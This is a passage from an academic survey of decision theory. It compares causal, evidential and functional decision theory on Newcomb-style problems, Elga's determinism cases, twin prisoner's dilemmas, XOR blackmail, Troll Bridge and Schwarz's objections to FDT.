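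Let d be the agent's credence that the facts determine her choice, and suppose she thinks the two choices equally likely and the predictor equally reliable whether or not they do. Assuming that the facts allow one-boxing removes half the cases in which they determine her choice, so

w = (d/2) / (1 − d/2) = d / (2 − d)

The same weight applies to two-boxing. If d is 0.01, taking one box is worth about $502,460 and taking both is worth about $498,540. She should take one box whenever d exceeds 2/981, or about 0.2%. Most people who have thought about determinism probably give it a higher probability than that, so on this theory most of them should take one box.

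The theory also has a discontinuity. Suppose the agent is certain that the past and the laws give one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 but don't determine which act she performs. Kment's theory then agrees with CDT, valuing one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she becomes certain that they do determine her act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because her credence that the million is in the box, given that the facts allow a certain act, changes just as abruptly. That explains the jump, but anyone who finds it implausible has a reason to doubt that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that the facts allow it.

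*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a version of Suzie's case that makes the problem more pressing. The laws now involve chance, and there is an 80% probability that she will lower her hand if a proposition Q about the past is true and raise it if Q is false. Bet 1 wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if Q is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if Q is false. Bet 1 is better by $2 either way, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take bet 2 gain 20 cents. Kment's theory agrees with CDT here and recommends bet 1. A two-boxer can readily accept this, since the case is like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 80% accurate. Someone who rejected bet 1 in the original case because it loses money will find the change of advice puzzling.

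Kment's theory is suppositional, so Elga's proof applies to it. It violates dominance when the agent believes that her act is predetermined, and in some cases it requires her to deny a theory she believes. In one example, her credence is 0.6 that L is true and determines that she will deny it, 0.1 that L is true and determines that she will assert it, and 0.3 that L is false and leaves both acts open. Given that the facts allow her to assert L, the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Given that they allow her to deny it, the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. On this theory, she should therefore deny L, although she is 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because the most likely way for L to be true would make asserting it impossible.

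### Letting the agent's credences change

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, instead challenges Elga's use of the same credences in both problems. As Death in Damascus shows, the prizes can change what an agent expects to do, and so her credences about anything that predicts her acts. Fusco treats the laws as such a predictor. An agent might start both of Elga's problems with the same credences but become sure of raising her hand in one and of keeping it down in the other. The letters in Elga's two inequalities would then stand for different numbers.

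Fusco illustrates this with an agent who can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go. If the agent starts with credence 0.75 that she will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent becomes sure that she will stay.

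In a separate problem, a richer predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is now better by $5 whatever the agent believes, so she becomes sure of going. The same starting credences have led to different acts and different final credences. Fusco's version of CDT is more permissive than Skyrms's and allows any ratifiable act, so the agent could also go to Secaucus for the $15.

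One could try to restore Elga's argument by offering both of his problems at once, so that whether the agent raises her hand settles both. Fusco replies that combining the prizes creates a new decision problem. If a correct answer about D is worth more than T, keeping her hand down no longer dominates raising it, so a two-boxer may do either.

This is a good answer to the combined problem, but the reply to the original proof seems incomplete. Fusco agrees that in Newcomb on the Past, the agent does better to keep her hand down whatever her credences about her acts, so this must also be better at the credences she has at the end of Betting on the Laws. Elga's proof also applies to those credences and shows that endorsing D can't be her best option given them. With a credence of 0.95 in D and the past held fixed, an agent who has become sure that she will endorse D values endorsing it at 0.95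 and denying it at 1.

The New Jersey problems don't have this difficulty. Someone who is sure of staying can consistently find staying better in the problem with $10 and $15, and going better in the problem with the bank account. To get the verdicts Elga wants, Fusco's agent would need to have different credences in the two problems and also suppose her acts differently.

### Holding different things fixed, or holding everything fixed

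Elga considers a theory on which the agent holds the laws fixed when betting on the laws, and the past fixed in Newcomb on the Past. The philosopher Calum McNamara has developed a similar, contextualist version of CDT. He attributes CDT's problems in deterministic worlds to a failure to notice that what would have happened if someone had acted differently depends on the context in which we ask.

This is true of ordinary speech, and it can let us answer yes to both of Elga's questions. But it is hard to specify which context goes with which decision without simply choosing the one that gives the desired answer. Elga thinks this will be especially hard when a single choice combines a bet on the laws with a prize that depends on the past, as in the combined problem above. Solomon considered a similar proposal and rejected it.

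Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, holds both the past and the laws fixed. An agent can then endorse D at her full credence and still keep her hand down in Newcomb on the Past. Elga's proof does not apply to the theory because it is not suppositional in his sense, since no possible world combines D and H with a lowered hand. The drawback is that the things that would be true if she acted differently may not all be true together in any possible world.

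Gallow's account doesn't seem to prevent Suzie's loss. If P is true, it would still have been true had she taken bet 1, so bet 1 dominates as before. His work on foreknowledge suggests how a causalist might accept this. It assumes that the future is as fixed as the past, and that the agent knows it. An act that the past determines is then no more fixed than any other future event, and what matters is what the act influences. A causalist would tell Suzie what two-boxers tell themselves, that the better prize was never available to her. This position is consistent, but it requires her to accept a bet that she knows she will lose.

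### Who still takes both boxes?

| Response | Endorses a deterministic theory it believes? | Suzie's bet | Takes both boxes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | No | Bet 1 | Always |
| Gallow | Yes | Bet 1, it seems | Always |
| Fusco | Yes, if the reply to Elga works | Bet 1, by dominance | Always |
| Dorr | Yes | Bet 2 | Unless the million depends on the exact past that determines the act |
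| Selective CDT | Only with a further repair | Bet 2 | Unless the agent takes the box's contents to leave only one lawful act |
| Kment | Not in every case | Bet 2 | Reliably only if the agent is almost sure that nothing predetermines her act |

A contextualist can take both boxes whenever the context holds the past fixed. Gallow and Fusco endorse two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, even when the agent believes that the past and the laws already determine her choice. Selective CDT and Kment's theory guarantee two-boxing only when she doesn't take her act to be predetermined in the relevant way, and Dorr's version of CDT has a similar exception. This exception also allows all three theories to recommend the winning bet to Suzie.

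## Playing against a copy of oneself: the comparison with functional decision theory

It was unclear whether FDT should treat the distant past as depending on Suzie's decision procedure. A game against someone who runs nearly the same procedure is a more direct test of the theory. An agent and her near-copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whichever choice the agent makes, the copy makes the same one 95% of the time. The agent cares only about her own payoff. The conditional expectations are:

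Cooperating: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9

Defecting: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1

EDT therefore recommends cooperating, and would do so whenever the copy matched her more than 75% of the time. CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. If c is the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate, the causal expectations are:

Cooperating: 2c

Defecting: 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the copy does. Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. The copy's cooperation adds 2 to the payoff of either choice, as the million dollars did, and defecting adds 1, as the second box added $1,000. The agent passes the averaging test for the same reason as before.

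FDT recommends cooperating if the agent and its copy match because they run the same procedure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the copy runs exactly the agent's procedure, and a 10% chance that it runs an unrelated procedure that cooperates half the time. The two then match 95% of the time, and FDT also assigns a value of 1.9 to cooperating and 1.1 to defecting.

### How FDT evaluates an act

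In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the agent and her copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's display. Both displays depend on the same mathematical fact, and they call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not linked in this way, because one would still be pink if the other had been green.

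An agent who follows FDT takes four steps:

1. She builds a model of her situation, consisting of her credences and a graph. One node stands for the output of her decision procedure, given her present beliefs, aims and observations. Arrows run from it to her own act and to anything else that depends on that output, such as her copy's act.
2. For each available act, she sets this node to that act with Pearl's do-operator, which updates only what depends on it.
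3. She works out the expected utility of each result.
4. She performs the act with the highest one.

In symbols, with S ranging over states of the world,

U(A) = Σ P(S | do(my procedure outputs A)) u(A, S)

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Soares, sums up functional decision theory with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent's model contains a node for the procedure that is using the model. This circularity is harmless because the agent doesn't need to know the node's value in advance, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

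As in Damascus, FDT's recommendation depends on why the correlation exists. Levinstein and Soares say that an agent who follows FDT takes both boxes if Newcomb's predictor looks only at eye colour. She would also defect against someone whose choices matched hers 95% of the time merely because they had similar upbringings.

FDT also differs in how it treats observations. Under CDT and EDT, the agent updates on what she sees, whereas under FDT, what she sees determines which node she sets. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor put in the million only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she sees the million, EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. Under FDT, she considers what would follow if her procedure's output on seeing two full boxes were "one box". With a 99% predictor, that output is worth about $990,000. The output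 "both boxes" is worth about $11,000, because she would probably have found the million-dollar box empty. FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, even though she can see it.

### A letter about termites

FDT agrees with EDT about playing against a copy, but it agrees with CDT about XOR Blackmail, a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to her, but only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

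Under EDT she pays, because given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1 million. Under CDT she refuses, because paying can't remove termites.

FDT also recommends refusing. Her procedure's output affects when the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. Suppose one house in ten has them. Homeowners who would pay get the letter only when their houses are sound, so they lose $1 million a tenth of the time and $1,000 the rest of the time, which averages $100,900. Homeowners who would refuse lose $100,000 on average. (The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* charges payers the $1,000 even when no letter arrives, but the ranking is the same.)

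The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the homeowner pays even if she knows everything about her own motives. This makes the case a better objection to EDT than the smoking lesion, and perhaps than Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since theories such as FDT also take one box.

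An evidentialist could answer that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. FDT's advantage appears only when we count all homeowners, including those who never receive the letter.

On this way of counting, FDT values refusing at −$100,000, but a homeowner who has the letter and is sure she will refuse is certain that she has termites and will lose $1 million. CDT never has this mismatch, because once an agent is sure of an act, CDT's value for it is what she expects to get. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the mismatch, because they regard the scenarios an agent imagines as tools for choosing, not as beliefs. But then FDT can fail the averaging test even when the agent is sure what she will do.

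### Supposing that arithmetic were different

A decision procedure with fixed inputs has a fixed output. If the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate" in the game with the copy, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. An ideal reasoner would know this and have credence 0 that the output is "defect". The probability that the copy defects given that the output is "defect" would then be undefined.

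FDT's formula uses the do-operator, so it avoids this problem. But it needs a graph that already specifies what would change if the output were different, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to construct one. Experiments can't help as they do with ordinary causes, because nobody can make a mathematical function have a different value.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* is a version of the referee report in which he advised a journal not to accept the paper without major revisions. He thinks FDT's suppositions violate the axioms of probability. When the agent supposes that her procedure outputs "defect", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, or she couldn't calculate anything. But arithmetic entails that the procedure outputs "cooperate". So she is certain of arithmetic but gives zero credence to something it entails, which no probability function allows.

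This is the narrowest of the four complaints about lawfulness, and two-boxers can answer it. If Schwarz is right, FDT does worse than CDT on the most basic test. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, but FDT would lose that support too, because the theorem assumes that suppositions yield coherent probabilities.

Schwarz has a related worry about proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that the procedure outputs "defect" would imply both that the copy defects and that it cooperates.

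Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT has the same trouble. In their view, a two-boxer who imagines taking one box changes her act but keeps her decision function the same, which is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz replies that when causalists imagine her taking one box, they also imagine her decision function outputting one-boxing. That seems right, since an agent whose decision procedure is a physical process in her brain could have had a slightly different brain.

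### Uncertainty about logic

Defenders of FDT reply that real agents aren't ideal reasoners. Someone who hasn't worked out the millionth digit of pi can reasonably have credence 0.1 that it is 7. Likewise, an agent who is still deliberating may have credence 0.5 that her procedure will output "defect". Conditional probabilities given that output are then well defined, and the expected payoffs in the game with the copy are again 1.9 and 1.1.

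The problem with this reply is that an agent who is unsure of her procedure's output already breaks the axiom about what must be true, if that axiom covers mathematics. One could restrict the axiom to what the agent can easily see to be true, much as Williamson and Sandgren restricted it for bets about the actual world. That change is sensible for agents with limited time, but it gives up the standard that critics of CDT usually appeal to.

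Uncertainty also gives the agent only *conditional* probabilities. If she evaluated acts by conditioning on her procedure's output, she would be using EDT's method on a different proposition. All correlations with the output would then affect her evaluation, including those that FDT is supposed to ignore.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, but they admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs a theory of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. That question did not arise in the game above because the copy ran, by assumption, either the same procedure or an unrelated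 one. A real near-copy might always run a slightly different procedure.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes two partial versions. One takes a graph with logical nodes as given, but nobody has a general method for drawing such graphs. The other adds "my procedure outputs A" as a premise and derives what follows. This version runs as code in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but according to Arbital it captures the intended idea only some of the time.

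Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents never face the problem. The phrase "my decision procedure" can mean one particular function, whose output couldn't have been different, or whichever function I happen to run, and I might have run another. On the second reading, "my decision procedure outputs *defect*" describes an ordinary possibility. The impossible supposition arises only for someone who is certain which function she runs and remains certain while supposing that its output is different. Hardly any human is in that position, but a computer program that can read its own source code might be. Kocurek notes that the search for a theory to guide such programs first led to FDT.

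The second reading works well if a predictor has examined the agent, since a different procedure would have led to a different prediction. It seems less helpful in the game with the copy, because if I had run a different procedure, my copy might not have done so too, unless whatever changed mine would also have changed hers. *Functional Decision Theory* considers a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. It objects that she would still have to imagine everyone who predicts her actual function behaving as if that function had changed.

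For agents who do know their own procedure, Kocurek answers Schwarz by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. When the agent supposes something impossible, we can interpret her as giving her words a different meaning, under which the supposition is true. Her credences can then obey the axioms as the theorist states them, even though she would call her supposition a contradiction. This answers the charge of incoherence but leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable, and FDT's recommendations depend on that choice. Kocurek, who favours CDT, says that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context.

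### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge shows what can go wrong when an agent relies on what it can prove about its own acts. A computer agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or try to cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and almost everyone believes it is consistent. The agent reasons within these axioms and crosses only if it has proved that the result will be at least as good as staying.

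It seems that the agent should cross. But *Troll Bridge* gives a proof that crossing leads to −10. The proof uses Löb's theorem: if the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true", they also prove X. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the axioms prove X, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Since it crosses, it must also have proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
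3. The axioms therefore give two different values for the same result, so they are inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge if the axioms are inconsistent, so the agent gets −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent can carry out steps 1 to 4 within the axioms, so by Löb's theorem the axioms prove X.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross, although the bridge would have held if it had. Every step of the proof is valid, and X is true, but only because the agent never crosses. In logic, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't cross.

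The agent crosses only when it has a proof that crossing is acceptable, so crossing despite a proof of disaster would be a sign that its reasoning had broken down. Despite this defense, Demski thinks the refusal to cross is unreasonable, because the refusal doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought it was that arithmetic is inconsistent. He says that agents who use EDT with probabilities make the same mistake if they give credence 1 to whatever they have proved. Tying an agent's beliefs less closely to logic could block the proof, but he finds this unsatisfying, since the agent would then make worse choices as its reasoning improved.

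Demski's solution is to keep counterfactual expectations separate from conditional ones. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10, and that it acts on this figure even if it has proved X. Crossing after such a proof would no longer show that the axioms are inconsistent, so step 2 fails and the proof doesn't go through. If the agent hasn't proved X, its conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations then agree in the agent's actual situation, so Demski's Dutch book can't exploit the agent. They differ only under the supposition that the agent has proved X, and that difference blocks the proof.

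If an agent calculated its counterfactual expectations by conditioning, they would equal its conditional expectations even inside that supposition, and the proof would go through. Demski therefore wants the agent to learn to match its counterfactual expectations to its conditional ones, rather than have them equal by definition. He has described this as a research programme and hasn't constructed such a theory.

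The version of FDT that adds the procedure's output as a premise is vulnerable to the Troll Bridge argument. The version that uses a graph avoids that argument if the graph is right, but it is still vulnerable to Demski's Dutch book in cases like the smoking lesion.

### Schwarz's other objections

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives terrible advice. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such offers. Schwarz objects that you have already received one, so you can no longer choose to avoid blackmail.

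The example requires a blackmailer who predicts very accurately. Suppose ruin is as bad for you as losing $100,000, and he approaches everyone he expects to pay. Then your expected loss is about $1 if you are someone who pays, and $100,000 times the chance that he approaches you by mistake if you are someone who refuses. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if he makes that mistake with fewer than about one refuser in 100,000; otherwise it recommends paying. Schwarz's objection still applies to the rare refuser who is approached, but our intuitions about such rare people may not be good evidence.

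One commenter on his post replied that with perfect predictors, the situations in which FDT agents do worse can't occur, and with imperfect ones, those situations are rarer than the ones in which FDT agents do better. The title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers questions about *Cheating Death in Damascus*, expresses a similar idea. Another defender suggested that the person facing the blackmailer may be only a version of you that the blackmailer is imagining, and that your decision determines whether you are real. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that.

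Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would compare how well agents choose in each situation, however it arose, and by that measure CDT agents generally do better. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claims of success to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent does or would behave. Schwarz points out that causalists don't think Newcomb's problem meets this condition, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Sjölander's measure, the average result of teaching everyone the same theory, would favour FDT over CDT when blackmailers can tell which theory someone follows, but a causalist could accept that and still pay the $1.

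Schwarz's case Procreation is meant to show that FDT can fail by a broader measure too. A man is deciding whether to have children, and having them would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and if he follows it, his life is much worse than that of a CDT agent in his place. A commenter objected that the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on. Schwarz answered that he never assumed a perfect link between the generations. A defender of FDT could also say that the comparison leaves out the people who were never born, though it seems strange to count them as having done badly.

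Defenders of FDT sometimes rely on a causalist style of reply themselves. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a version of Joyce's Murder Lesion in which one person in five has the lesion, and shooting is worth 10 without it and −30 with it. The lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that it affects which procedure controls the agent. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion have a habit of shooting and the rest a habit of abstaining, while these proportions are reversed in people without it. The habit overrides FDT's advice nine times in ten. FDT considers only the cases where its advice takes effect, and values shooting there at

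0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

so it recommends shooting. With these figures, people who shoot average about −11.8, and people who abstain get 0. Levinstein and Soares say that the shooters' poor results come from factors outside FDT's control. That is much like what two-boxers say about an empty box.

Neal uses a similar case to locate the disagreement. He gives a series of problems running from the ordinary smoking lesion, through a lesion that affects which decision rule people use, to Newcomb's problem. He thinks CDT is right about all of them, and asks those who disagree which is the first problem where they reject CDT's answer. In his view, FDT should still recommend smoking when the lesion affects the decision rule, because it doesn't matter to you what other people with the same rule decide. FDT's defenders would say that they disagree with CDT when something evaluates the agent's procedure,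 as a predictor does and a lesion doesn't. They still need the missing theory of similarity to determine how closely a predictor must follow that procedure.

Schwarz thinks there is a simpler way to design agents who cooperate with their copies, which is to change what they care about. If each player in the opening game values the other's payoff as much as her own, the totals are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
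|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends it. Likewise, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer would refuse to pay. These agents don't have to suppose anything impossible. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem almost never arises in worlds like ours. His proposal doesn't recommend that a selfish agent cooperate, but he doesn't think she should.
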